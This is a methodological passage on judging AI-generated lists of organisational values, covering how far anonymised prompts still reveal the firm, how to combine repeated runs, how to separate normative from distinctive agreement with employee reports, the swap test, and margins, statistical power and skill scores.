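Removing a name does not always hide the organisation. Efe and colleagues replaced the names of companies and people in their transcripts, but their larger model still gave the company's exact stock-market symbol for 66% of the transcripts. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), models read news with the company's name removed and chose between four possible companies. Commercial models chose correctly in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for guesses made without reading the news. A smaller open model chose correctly in only 32%, so a prompt that hides the firm from one model may not hide it from another.

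Even a one-line prompt can identify a firm without naming it, though transcripts and news contain far more clues. "Cast members" suggests Disney, and an exact founding date or headcount may point to a single company. If such a clue stays in the no-name prompt, the baseline will contain information about the organisation, and the evaluator will underestimate how much the organisation's particulars contribute.

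Adjectives in a prompt can reveal an organisation's values even when the prompt doesn't name it. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini answered a workplace questionnaire as 114 invented industrial workers. All 114 gave more favourable answers when the prompt described a supportive workplace. A no-name prompt about "a friendly, award-winning employer" would therefore be a poor baseline, because it already contains part of the answer.

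Removing only the most obvious clue may change little. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the attribute that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers, the second most influential attribute became the strongest for 13 of the 15 questions. An evaluator who deletes "bridge builder" but leaves "steel", "cranes" and "site crews" will probably still get "safety" in the model's list of values.

The evaluator can test whether a prompt reveals the organisation by asking the same model, in a new conversation, which organisation the prompt describes. The test is more sensitive if the evaluator asks several times and offers four similar firms as options, including the right one, because a model may pick the right name from a list even when it can't produce it unaided. If the model picks the right firm much more than a quarter of the time, the evaluator should also offer the same options without the description,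 because the model may just be picking the best-known name.

It is also a mistake to remove too much from documents. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models predict cuts in companies' credit ratings from transcripts. They used events after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. The models predicted better from the original text than from versions without names and figures. The researchers explain that a plan to lay off 10,000 people may be a sign of trouble at a failing retailer but of discipline at a profitable technology company, and that a model can't tell which once the name and number are gone. If a list gets worse after the evaluator removes names from a handbook, the model may have lost context it needed to understand the handbook, as well as anything it learned about the firm in training.

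### Combining repeated runs into one list

A language model can give a different list each time it receives the same prompt. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) warns that results may still vary slightly because of how providers group requests and which hardware they use. A comparison of one named list with one no-name list could therefore show a difference of a match or two by chance.

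The evaluator should choose the number of runs in advance and use it for every prompt. If a value appears in half of the runs, the standard error of that share is 11 percentage points with 20 runs, 7 with 50 and 5 with 100. Fifty is a reasonable default, since short prompts cost little. The evaluator should also alternate between prompts, so that any change the provider makes during the test affects all of them.

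To combine the runs, the evaluator translates each list into the common vocabulary, counts how many runs contain each value, and keeps the ten most frequent. If two values tie for the last place, the evaluator keeps the one with the better average rank.

A combined list can score differently from a typical single run. Suppose employees report safety and thrift, and the named prompt produces safety in 80% of runs and thrift in 30%. A single run matches 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 of these values on average. The combined list includes safety but probably not thrift, so it probably matches only 1. Combining the runs would then remove the value that was more likely to be specific to the firm. But if employees reported quality instead of thrift, and the prompt produced it in 70% of runs, a single run would match 1.5 values on average and the combined list would match 2.

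If a manager will run the prompt once and use the result, the evaluator should score each run separately and average the scores. If the organisation will combine many runs into one list, the evaluator should combine runs in the same way before scoring. In both cases, the no-name baselines need the same treatment as the named lists. Comparing the best of 50 named lists with an average no-name list would make the named prompt look better even if the name had no effect.

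Running the model more times gives a more precise picture of its output, but 50 lists from one model can't replace the views of 50 employees. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer as the same 1,000 synthetic people three times. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation in real people's answers that their profiles could not explain.

### Starting again when the model changes

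A no-name list depends on which model wrote it. When Gemini and GPT-5-mini were given identical descriptions of the same Europeans, Gemini's answers about whether most people can be trusted averaged 0.56 standard deviations below the real ones, while GPT-5-mini's averaged 0.49 above. In the test with invented industrial workers, two OpenAI models gave the same answer to only 34.1% of the questions. If the generated list comes from one model and the no-name list from another, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference between the lists comes from the organisation's details or the change of model.

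The choice of model can reverse a conclusion. Boustanifar and Mansouri had seven models score the same transcripts, then used the scores to study how share prices reacted to what executives said. For some measures, the same statistical method estimated a positive relationship with one model's scores and a negative one with another's. A margin that the evaluator finds with one model may therefore disappear or change sign with another.

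When the model changes, the evaluator should rerun the whole ladder, including the prompts that contain no information about the organisation. The employee reports remain usable as long as they are recent. Many providers offer dated model versions, which are safer to use than a general name that may later refer to a different version. Saving the exact prompts, settings, dates and raw output also helps.

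Providers eventually withdraw old model versions, so it is best to run the no-name prompt on the same day as the original one. If a company wrote its value list two years ago with a model that is no longer available, nobody can find out what that model would have written without the company's name. The evaluator can still compare the old list with the most-frequent and industry-average lists. But to measure what the company's details contribute, the evaluator would have to generate a new list with a current model, and the result would apply only to that new list.

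## Separating shared agreement from distinctive agreement

Comparing a generated list with a baseline shows which scores higher. If every value has a rating, an evaluator can also subtract what employees report at organisations in general and measure the agreement that remains. With reports from several organisations, the evaluator can check whether a list fits its own organisation's employees better than it fits employees elsewhere.

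### Why unrelated organisations have similar profiles

A profile is a set of ratings on many values. The employee profiles of two firms chosen at random, such as a shipyard and a law firm, will usually correlate positively. In the published average ratings for the Organizational Culture Profile, "an emphasis on quality" gets 74.9 out of 100 and "not being constrained by many rules" gets 41.9. Most workforces will therefore rate quality above freedom from rules, and each shared ranking like this raises the correlation between their profiles.

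Psychologists met this problem when they compared personality profiles. *A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008) separates the similarity of two profiles from their normativeness (how closely each resembles the average profile) and their distinctiveness (how each departs from it). *A More Complete Picture of Personality* (Borkenau and Leising, 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary man, Tim, who scores 5 for laziness, 7 for self-assurance and 7 for friendliness on a scale from 0 to 9. Tim scores higher for friendliness than for laziness, as nearly everyone does. But compared with the average person, who scores 3, 6 and 8, he is lazier, more self-assured and less friendly.

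Any two people's profiles tend to resemble each other because both resemble the average, and Borkenau and Leising conclude that this probably accounts for most of the agreement between two raw profiles. They also credit Wood and Furr (2016) with showing that some apparent effects of similarity are effects of favourability, since two flattering descriptions look alike whoever they describe. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* points out that someone who knows only what people are typically like can form a fairly accurate impression of a stranger. A language model can do the same for a firm it has never encountered.

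The published ratings allow a rough estimate of how much this matters for organisations. The averages of the 54 values have a standard deviation of about 8 points, while individual answers about any one value have a standard deviation of about 28. The table shows the results if 50 employees answer at each organisation and differences between organisations account for either 2% or 10% of the variation in individual answers. Both percentages are illustrative, and the calculation ignores differences in how generously people rate.

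| Expected correlation | Organisations account for 2% | Organisations account for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Employee reports from two random organisations | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Average profile with one organisation's reports | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Perfect list with that organisation's reports | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Perfect list with those reports, after subtracting the average from both | 0.71 | 0.92 |

If organisations differ little, a perfect list can score only 0.09 higher than the average profile. A generated list that scores 0.80 would look excellent but would do worse than the average profile.

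### Three correlations and an example

The calculation needs three profiles that cover the same values on the same scale. E contains the employees' average ratings, G the ratings in the generated list, and N the normative profile (the average ratings at other organisations). The model therefore has to rate every value instead of naming a few. With r standing for the correlation across values:

overall agreement = r(G, E)

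normative agreement = r(N, E)

distinctive agreement = r(G − N, E − N)

Normative agreement is the score that the average profile would get if someone submitted it as the organisation's list. Distinctive agreement shows whether the generated list departs from the average in the same way as the employees' reports do.

The following example has five values and invented ratings.

| Value | Average | Employees | Generated list | Employees minus average | Generated list minus average |
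|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality | 80 | 75 | 85 | −5 | +5 |
| teamwork | 70 | 60 | 75 | −10 | +5 |
| fairness | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| innovation | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| frugality | 40 | 55 | 30 | +15 | −10 |

Overall agreement is 0.78, lower than the 0.85 that the average profile scores without any information about the firm. Distinctive agreement is −0.98. These employees report more frugality than usual, less teamwork and less emphasis on quality, and the model predicted the opposite on all three.

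The arithmetic shows how a list can be so wrong about the firm and still score 0.78. The numerator of a correlation is a sum of products, one for each value, of the two profiles' distances from their own means. Here the sum is 625, and it splits into four parts:

625 = 1000 + 350 − 500 − 225

The 1000 comes from the average profile, which both sides share. The 350 arises because the model exaggerated the average pattern, and the −500 because the employees' reports are flatter than the average. Only the −225 comes from comparing the model's departures from the average with the employees'.

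The figure of −0.98 needs some caution because the generated list is almost a stretched copy of the average profile (the two correlate at 0.99). A model that always exaggerates the usual pattern will get negative distinctive agreement when employees' reports are flatter than average and positive agreement when they are steeper. The evaluator can remove this effect by using a straight line to predict each profile from the average, then correlating the prediction errors. The result here is −0.95, but the model's errors are at most 3.5 points, so there is very little variation left to correlate. The safest reading is that the model exaggerated the average profile and added nothing particular to this firm. A real test also needs far more than five values, since changing one rating could alter the result completely.

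Spearman's correlation leads to the same conclusion. The generated list and the average profile rank the five values in the same order, so both score 0.87 against the employees. Distinctive agreement is −0.97. To calculate it, the evaluator has to subtract the average profile from the generated and employee ratings before ranking the differences.

If the generated ratings are identical to the average, distinctive agreement is undefined because there are no departures to correlate. Recording it as zero is reasonable, since such a list contains nothing specific.

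### Which average to subtract

The evaluator should subtract each value's average rating across organisations. Subtracting an organisation's own mean from all its ratings is an easy mistake, and it has no effect because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of each profile. Carlier and colleagues, who compared similarity measures on emotion ratings, recommend subtracting item averages when a common pattern shapes every profile. With raw ratings, they found high correlations for all couples at all times, which made it almost impossible to distinguish close matches from poor ones.

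A model that describes every firm favourably can appear to agree with employees about what is distinctive about their firm, even after the evaluator subtracts the employees' average. Suppose that a model rates fairness at 85 for every firm, and that a contented workforce rates it at 75. Both ratings are above the published average of 62.9, so they count as distinctive agreement, even though the model's rating doesn't depend on the firm.

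Subtracting the model's average rating across organisations solves this problem. If the same model rates 20 organisations and its average for fairness is 85, a fairness rating of 85 for this firm becomes zero. Research on couples uses the same method. *The Link Between Perceptual Congruence and Couple Relationship Satisfaction in Dyadic Coping* (Iafrate, Bertoni and colleagues, 2012) subtracts the average man's answers from each man's and the average woman's from each woman's.

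In some research the choice of average would hardly matter. Borkenau and Leising cite a study in which the average self-description correlated at 0.95 with the average description by acquaintances. Nobody has shown that models and employees agree this closely about the typical organisation. An evaluator who has a generated profile for only one organisation can't compute the model's average, and the no-name prompt is the best substitute.

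There are other ways to handle favourability and spread. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* keeps the raw profiles and adds their positivity to the statistical model as a separate predictor. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* converts each trait to standard deviations from the average, which stops traits with a wide spread from dominating the result. An evaluator who converts organisational values in this way should check that the spread reflects real differences between organisations, because dividing by a very small spread magnifies noise.

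### How much agreement disappears

Studies of couples show how much of partners' agreement can be shared with everyone else. Iafrate and colleagues asked 281 Italian couples how they supported each other under stress, and correlated the partners' descriptions of themselves across ten questions. Average similarity was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.81 before they subtracted the average answers and 0.21 afterwards. They also cite an American study of parents' views on raising young children, in which agreement between mothers and fathers fell from 0.61 to 0.13. In the Italian data, the remaining similarity was reliably above zero, so the couples had something in common beyond what they shared with everyone else.

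The best evidence from organisations concerns job satisfaction. Wood and colleagues measured how well 723 participants fitted their organisations by correlating each person's actual and ideal ratings. Lowman and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, report that this fit was strongly related to job satisfaction. People whose fit was one standard deviation higher were, on average, 0.64 standard deviations more satisfied.

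An organisation that suits one person's ideal usually also suits the average person's ideal, because most people want similar things. A link between personal fit and happiness therefore doesn't show that people are happier because an organisation suits their individual tastes. To separate the effect of individual tastes from that of shared ones, the researchers added a measure of how well each person's actual organisation matched the average ideal. The coefficient for personal fit fell from 0.64 to 0.14 and was no longer statistically significant, while the coefficient for the shared ideal was 0.43. So most of the effect that seemed to come from individual tastes came from preferences that nearly everyone shares.

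The study does not establish the direction of the effect. The same people reported their satisfaction and described their organisation, and Borkenau and Leising review evidence that people describe those they like in more normative terms. Satisfied employees might therefore describe an ordinary employer as close to everyone's ideal. A non-significant 0.14 is also compatible with a small effect of personal tastes. Lowman and colleagues suspect that shared preferences also explain much of the 0.36 coefficient that O'Reilly, Chatman and Caldwell reported in 1991, but they are extrapolating and did not reanalyse the 1991 data.

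The study applies to value lists only as a warning about method, because it tested fit with preferences rather than the accuracy of a description. Wood and colleagues also used the average ideal, because satisfaction depends on what people want. A test of accuracy needs the average actual ratings instead.

### Why shared preferences still matter

The average still matters, even when it is subtracted. Lowman and colleagues argue that shared preferences are often the main reason a workplace suits the people in it. On their account, opportunities for professional growth and high pay for good performance make people more satisfied because nearly everyone values them. In a university press release about the 2019 study, Wood gave the example of an employee with a dog, who might be happier if the office allowed pets but would probably gain more from an employer with the qualities that most people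 want (Culverhouse College of Business).

Lowman and colleagues conclude that organisations with little money or too few staff, such as charities and employers of nurses, may do better to provide what most employees want than to spend resources on individual tastes. They acknowledge that distinctive preferences may matter more when shared expectations are not on people's minds, or when the average rating of an item is near the middle of the scale. They also accept that a preference motivates someone because that person has it, however many others share it.

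The same reasoning applies to a firm choosing instructions for a chatbot. Fairness may not set the firm apart, but customers and staff could rightly object if it were left out. A low distinctive score is a reason to stop describing the list as specific to this firm, but not a reason to delete fairness from it. Lowman and colleagues similarly oppose removing widely desired items from questionnaires, and want researchers to separate the normative and distinctive components instead. It is best to report both components alongside overall agreement, as Borkenau and Leising recommend for personality profiles.

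### The swap test

The swap test asks whether a list fits the right organisation. It needs employee reports from several organisations, all in the same format, and a generated list for each organisation from the same model and prompt. The evaluator then takes four steps:

1. Score every generated list against the employee reports of every organisation.
2. For each list, subtract its average score at the other organisations from its score at its own.
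3. Average these differences across all the lists.
4. Count how often a list scores highest with its own organisation's employees. The share of lists that do so is the identification rate.

With K organisations, guessing gives an average identification rate of 1/K, which is 25% for four organisations and 5% for 20. If the correct organisation ties with one other for first place, the list gets half a point. Each organisation should contribute the same number of respondents, because larger samples are less noisy and any list tends to score higher against them.

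The invented correlations below come from four firms. Each row is one list, and each column is one group of employees.

| Generated list | Hospital staff | Bank staff | Bridge builder staff | Software staff | Own minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | **0.74** | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Bank | 0.54 | **0.62** | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Bridge builder | 0.59 | 0.49 | **0.72** | 0.66 | 0.14 |
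| Software | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | **0.80** | 0.27 |

The average difference is 0.15. Three of the four lists score highest with their own organisation's staff, so the identification rate is 75%, but four organisations are too few for any firm conclusion.

The bank's list fits the software staff better than it fits the bank's own staff. Lists written for other firms also score 0.66 to 0.70 with the software staff but only 0.49 to 0.52 with the bank's staff, presumably because the software staff's reports are close to the average profile and so are easier to match. Of the four lists, the bank's own still fits the bank's staff best. An evaluator can compare both how each list fits different staffs and how different lists fit each staff, or run the whole test on distinctive agreement, which removes most of the advantage of typical organisations.

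The identification rate discards information, because a list whose own organisation ranks second out of 20 counts as a failure, just like one whose organisation ranks last. Also reporting the average rank of the right organisation solves this. Kellaway's parlour game with 24 managers produced a kind of identification rate, but it measured people's memory of official statements.

### What the swap test and the baselines each miss

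A model that gives every firm the same list always fails the swap test. If the model had written the hospital's list for all four firms, the differences between own and other scores would be 0.16, −0.16, −0.05 and 0.05, which add up to zero. This happens with any fixed list, because each firm's score counts once as "own" and is spread equally over the other firms' comparisons. The list would also score highest with the hospital's staff every time, so it would identify one firm out of four, which is the chance rate.

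The swap test can therefore expose a generic list that beats a weak baseline. Suppose a model writes the same ten values for every firm and matches six of the values employees report, while a list of the most frequent official values matches four. The model's list matches two more only because it is closer to what employees generally report, but an evaluator with no other baseline might think the model had learned something about each firm. The swap difference is zero because every firm gets the same list. A most-frequent list built from employee reports would also reveal the problem, but the swap test doesn't require a strong baseline.

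Comparing a model's list with the views of staff at several organisations can also reveal that the model has confused one organisation with another. If it mistakes a regional bank for a larger bank with a similar name, its list may fit the larger bank's staff best. Comparing the same list with a generic baseline would show a poor margin but not the cause.

A list can pass the swap test and still be less accurate than a generic one, which only a comparison with a baseline reveals. Suppose the most-frequent list matches five of the values that an organisation's employees report, while the model's list for that organisation matches three there and an average of two at other organisations. The model's list contains some specific information, since it fits its own organisation better, but a firm that wanted an accurate description would be better off with the generic list. The model may have replaced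 common values that employees do report with unusual ones that they mostly don't.

A list can also score well on the swap test because it reflects the firm's industry rather than the firm itself. In the example with four firms, the bridge builder's list might score well just because it includes safety and careful work, which neither the bank nor the software company emphasises. To rule this out, the evaluator can add the industry-average list as a baseline or compare the bridge builder with other bridge builders.

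### Noise in the differences

Subtracting the average over many organisations removes the pattern they share, which is much of what the employee reports reliably measure. It leaves the reports' sampling noise, because the average contains little noise of its own. If organisations account for 2% of the variation in individual answers and 50 employees respond, the highest expected score for a perfect list falls from 0.92 to 0.71. A distinctive agreement of 0.40 is then better than it looks, because it is more than half of that maximum.

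The problem is familiar in research on how well people fit their organisations. Lowman (2019), in *A Connectionist Model of the Ideal Organization*, cites Edwards's argument that difference scores tend to be less reliable than the measures they come from. Scores for the similarity of two profiles can be unreliable even without subtraction. *Personality similarity predicts synchronous neural responses in fMRI and EEG data* calculated the similarity of each pair of people separately from two halves of a personality questionnaire, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.27, probably in part because the questionnaire was short.

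An evaluator should therefore estimate a separate noise ceiling for distinctive agreement by subtracting the normative profile from both halves of the workforce before correlating them. More respondents raise the ceiling. In the 2% case, surveying 200 employees instead of 50 would raise it from 0.71 to about 0.90.

It also helps to include values on which organisations differ. Lowman had 46 nursing students rate the features of an ideal employer, and a large-city location and a religious affiliation both averaged about 70 out of 100. The standard deviation was 24 for location and 18 for affiliation, so Lowman judged location the better indicator of individual preferences. A test of organisations should use the spread between organisations, because disagreement among colleagues also produces a wide spread in individual ratings. The evaluator should select the values before seeing the evaluated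 organisation's results.

The wording of the survey may also matter. Borkenau and Leising describe an experiment in which people watched videos of strangers and then judged their personalities. Those told to be as accurate as possible gave descriptions that were less like the average person and better matched what was distinctive about each stranger. Other research they review found the same pattern as people got to know each other. By analogy, employees might give more specific reports if the survey asks them to be accurate about this organisation in particular, and long-serving employees might be more specific than recent recruits. Nobody seems to have tested either idea on value lists.

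### Choosing the comparison organisations

Distinctive agreement depends on which organisations the average covers. If a hospital's staff rate safety at 90 and the average across all industries is 60, safety is 30 points above average. If the average across hospitals is 92, the same rating is two points below average. A list that puts safety far above the general average would therefore raise its distinctive agreement when compared against all industries and lower it when compared against hospitals.

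*Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* explains that the career interests of two randomly paired people of the same sex should correlate positively on average, while those of a randomly paired man and woman should correlate negatively. A father and son can therefore have similar interests simply because both are male. One remedy is to subtract a separate average for each group, as *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* does for men and women.

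For organisations, the evaluator can calculate distinctive agreement twice, once after subtracting the average ratings of all organisations and once after subtracting the industry's average ratings. If agreement is high in the first calculation but disappears in the second, the list describes the industry rather than the organisation. If the industry has few members, the evaluator can move its average ratings towards the overall average before subtracting them.

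The choice also affects the swap test. Picking out a hospital from among nine other hospitals is much harder than from among nine other kinds of organisation, although the chance rate is 10% in both cases. An identification rate therefore means little unless the evaluator says which organisations took part.

A group of admired employers may be especially hard to tell apart. Borkenau and Leising report that people's descriptions of those they like resemble one another, while their descriptions of those they dislike vary more. They suggest there may be few ways to be ideal and many ways to fall short. If the same pattern holds when employees describe employers, a model could be worse at telling award-winning workplaces apart than at telling apart those in a mixed set, even with the same amount of information about each.

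### Lists without ratings

Subtraction needs ratings, but many generated lists and employee reports are just unranked words. For these, the evaluator can weight values by rarity instead. For each value on the generated list, the evaluator finds the share p of other organisations whose employees report it. The value earns 1 − p points if this organisation's employees report it too, and loses p points if they don't. Matching a value that employees report at 60% of other organisations earns 0.40 points, while matching one reported at 5% earns 0.95.

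Suppose that a firm's employees report quality, collaboration, safety, loyalty and thrift. Two lists of five values each match three of them.

| Value | Share of other organisations | Do these employees report it? | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality | 60% | yes | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| collaboration | 55% | yes | +0.45 | not listed |
| results | 50% | no | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| respect | 45% | no | −0.45 | −0.45 |
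| safety | 20% | yes | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| thrift | 5% | yes | not listed | +0.95 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.70** | **+1.20** |

The two lists tie on an ordinary count of matches, but list B scores higher because it matches thrift instead of collaboration. The score is the number of matches minus the average number the same list would get at other organisations. For list A, that is 3 − 2.30.

Any fixed list has an average score of zero across the organisations that supplied the shares, so a model can't gain by giving every firm the same values, whether common or rare. At a single firm, a generic list can still score above zero by luck. If no other value has a share above 20%, list A is the five most common values, and its 0.70 means only that these employees report more of them than usual. The evaluator should therefore calculate the same score for the baselines.

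A single rare match has a large effect, so the result may depend on one coding decision, such as whether "careful with money" counts as thrift. The shares for rare values are also the least certain. In a small pool, a value that no other organisation reports would get a share of zero, so guessing it would carry no penalty. Replacing zero with a small share, fixed in advance, avoids this. The weights also don't account for order, so a list that puts thrift first gets the same score as one that puts it last.

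## Deciding how large the margin must be

No accepted threshold exists for how far a generated list must beat a generic baseline before it counts as specific to an organisation. Survey research, the nearest field, has no such threshold either. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), reports that there is no consensus on when, if ever, AI-generated answers can stand in for human ones. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), which tests 15 language models against seven social surveys, says that researchers still lack a coherent framework for judging such data. SynthBench, a benchmark website for synthetic respondents, requires a product to beat a language model that knows nothing about the respondent, but sets no minimum margin. The uninformed model scores about 0.58,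 so a product that scored 0.59 would pass, even though two halves of a human panel agree at about 0.99.

A universal threshold may not be possible. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had four models answer questions about AI while playing thousands of real European survey respondents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched individuals' answers most closely, but GPT-4.1 mini better reproduced how much people differed. On general attitudes to AI, the spread of GPT's answers was 85% of the real spread, against 54% for Claude. The researchers decline to combine such results into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary, and argue that the standard should depend on what the data are for.

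An evaluator of value lists therefore has to set a standard for each project. It helps to ask separately whether the margin is above zero, whether it is large enough to matter, and how much of the attainable gain it represents, because a result can be good by one measure and poor by another.

### Testing the margin against zero

In this invented example, a model lists ten values for each of 40 organisations, and the agreement score is the share of the ten that employees also report. The generated lists average 0.52, the best generic baseline (the industry-average list) averages 0.46, and the noise ceiling averages 0.70. The margin over that baseline is 0.06, or six extra matches for every ten organisations.

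To check whether this could be luck, the evaluator subtracts the baseline's score from the generated list's score at each organisation. The 40 paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, so their average has a standard error of 0.15/√40, or 0.024. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the margin, from 0.01 to 0.11, which excludes zero, so the generated lists probably beat the baseline at organisations like these.

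Pairing matters because some organisations are easy for any list to match. If each set of scores has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the two sets correlate at 0.72, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. An evaluator who treated the two sets as unrelated would get an interval from −0.03 to 0.15 and would miss the improvement.

The unit of analysis has to be the organisation, not the employee. Suppose each of the 40 organisations has 100 respondents, and the evaluator scores all 4,000 respondents separately and finds a standard deviation of 0.30. The interval would shrink to between 0.051 and 0.069. That precision is false because the model wrote only 40 lists. A hundred employees of one bank can show whether the bank's list is good, but not how well the model describes other organisations.

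A bootstrap gives the interval without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve:

1. Draw 40 organisations at random from the 40, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average their paired differences.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Each organisation's scores stay together in every draw. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, resample forecasting scores the same way and say that forecasters seldom quantify this uncertainty rigorously. If several organisations belong to one parent company, the evaluator should draw them as a group, since they aren't independent.

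A permutation test instead estimates how often chance would produce a margin this large. If neither list is really better, each paired difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the evaluator flips the signs at random, averages the differences, and repeats this thousands of times. In the example, about 2% of the averages would be at least 0.06 from zero in either direction, so the p-value is about 0.02. The test needs more than a few organisations. Five differences have only 32 combinations of signs, so even a list that scores higher at all five organisations gets a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06.

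### Setting the smallest margin of interest

A margin can be real but useless. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site by meteorologists, distinguishes a forecast's quality from its value. Its example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but doesn't help anyone make a decision.

The smallest margin of interest is the smallest improvement that would change what someone does. The idea comes from psychology and medicine, where researchers specify a smallest effect size of interest and then test whether the data rule out effects that large. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes how the method spread when psychologists wanted to publish informative results from failed replications. The evaluator should write down this margin before computing any results, because someone who has already seen an interval from 0.01 to 0.11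 can easily argue that 0.01 is enough.

The margin can be based on how the list will be used. Medical researchers sometimes base theirs on what patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100 mm pain scale for people with lower back pain, on which 9 mm is the point where patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". An evaluator could similarly show employees at a few pilot organisations two unlabelled lists that differ by a known number of matches, and ask which describes their employer better. If they can't tell the lists apart until one has two more matches, a single extra match probably matters little to people who will only read the list. It could matter more if the list is used in a chatbot's instructions, where one extra value could affect thousands of answers.

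Another way to set the margin is to compare the cost of an AI-generated list with that of an employee survey. Suppose a survey costs $24,000 and would raise agreement from the baseline's 0.46 to the ceiling of 0.70, or $1,000 for each 0.01. If generating and checking a list costs $3,000, the list must beat the baseline by at least 0.03 to be as cost-effective as the survey. This assumes that every 0.01 is worth the same, which is doubtful, because a firm that needs an accurate list may have no use for one that scores 0.49, even at a low price.

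A handful of interviews is often the most natural comparison, because a manager who doubts the model can talk to five people instead. The evaluator can estimate how well those interviews would do from employee reports already in hand. At each organisation, the evaluator picks five employees at random, makes a list from their answers, fills any gaps from the industry-average list, and scores the result against the remaining employees, so that the five are not partly matched against themselves. If these lists average 0.51 over many draws, five interviews give a margin of 0.05, and a generated list with a smaller margin is less useful than the interviews. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops a formal version of this idea for yes-or-no survey questions, expressing a model's fidelity as the number of real people it effectively represents.

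Some researchers fall back on less satisfactory methods. According to *Equivalence Tests*, most psychological theories don't state which effects are too small to count, so the smallest effect researchers study often depends on how large a sample they can collect. A threshold set this way reflects what they can detect rather than what matters. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, found no substantive basis for a threshold and used a conventional small effect, a tenth of a standard deviation. In the forty-organisation example, that would be a margin of 0.015, or about one extra match for every seven organisations, which is probably too small to affect any decision.

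Suppose that the evaluator has settled on 0.05, the value of five interviews. The observed margin of 0.06 is larger, but the list still fails the requirement, because the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.11 and the true margin could easily be below 0.05. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* rules out a worthwhile effect if the whole interval lies inside the range of effects too small to matter, and concludes that the effect is large enough if the whole interval lies outside that range. Here the interval includes values on both sides of 0.05, so it doesn't show that the margin is large enough or that it is too small.

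### How many organisations the test needs

Power is the chance that a test detects a margin that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the approximate number of organisations is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / margin)²

With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a true margin of 0.06, this gives 49 organisations, or about 51 for an ordinary t-test. The example study used 40, which gave it a power of only about 70%, so an identical study would miss the margin about three times in ten.

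To show that the margin exceeds 0.05 instead of zero, the evaluator replaces the margin in the formula with its distance from 0.05. The numbers can become absurd:

| True margin | Organisations needed to show it exceeds 0 | Organisations needed to show it exceeds 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 49 | about 1,770 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 71 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 18 |

If the true margin is 0.06, no realistic project will prove that it is more than 0.05. An evaluator who expects a margin that close to the requirement should know before starting that the result will probably be inconclusive. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* describes how to plan a study for this stricter test.

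The number of organisations often depends on how many will share employee data. *Sample Size Justification* (2023) includes resource constraints among six ways to justify a sample size, and an evaluator with 12 willing firms can reasonably use all 12. But it is then worth reporting the smallest observed margin that could have reached significance, as *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends. That margin is 0.048 with 40 organisations and 0.107 with ten. With ten, the generated lists would need more than one extra match per organisation to reach significance, and a non-significant result would be largely uninformative.

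The evaluator can also make the differences less noisy by including more employees per organisation and running each prompt more times. If this reduced the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.12, the number of organisations needed to detect a difference of 0.06 would fall from 49 to about 31.

### The share of the attainable gain

A margin of 0.06 is modest if a perfect list could have gained 0.50 and impressive if it could have gained only 0.08. The skill score takes this into account:

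skill = margin / (noise ceiling − baseline)

In the example, the skill score is 0.06 / (0.70 − 0.46), or 0.25, so the generated lists achieved a quarter of the possible improvement over the best baseline. A score of 0 means no improvement, 1 means the lists reached the ceiling, and a negative score means they did worse than the baseline.

The formula comes from weather forecasting. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) traces it to a 1985 chapter by Murphy and Daan. Meteorologists needed it because a forecaster in a dry place can be right most of the time without any skill. JWGFVR gives a made-up year of rain forecasts that were correct on 304 days out of 365, or 83%. It rained on 105 days, so predicting no rain every day would have been correct on 260 days, or 71%. The forecasts were correct on 44 more days than this baseline, which was wrong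 on 105, so their skill score is 44/105, or 0.42.

The choice of baseline changes the skill score. The same forecasts score 0.61 against random guessing with the same proportion of rainy days, a version of the score identical to Cohen's kappa. JWGFVR warns that chance is usually not the best baseline and suggests long-term averages, known as climatology, or a forecast that repeats the most recent observation. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores* describes the usual baseline as a forecast that takes no effort or knowledge, such as the average temperature for the date. The most-frequent list is the equivalent baseline for organisational values.

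Other fields have used the formula too. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) rates methods for explaining AI climate predictions with it, using a random explanation as the baseline. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of AI models as survey respondents, uses a more demanding reference, the answer frequencies of other respondents. It also describes earlier work that judged AI versions of 1,052 Americans against how consistently each person repeated their own answers, a noise ceiling for individuals.

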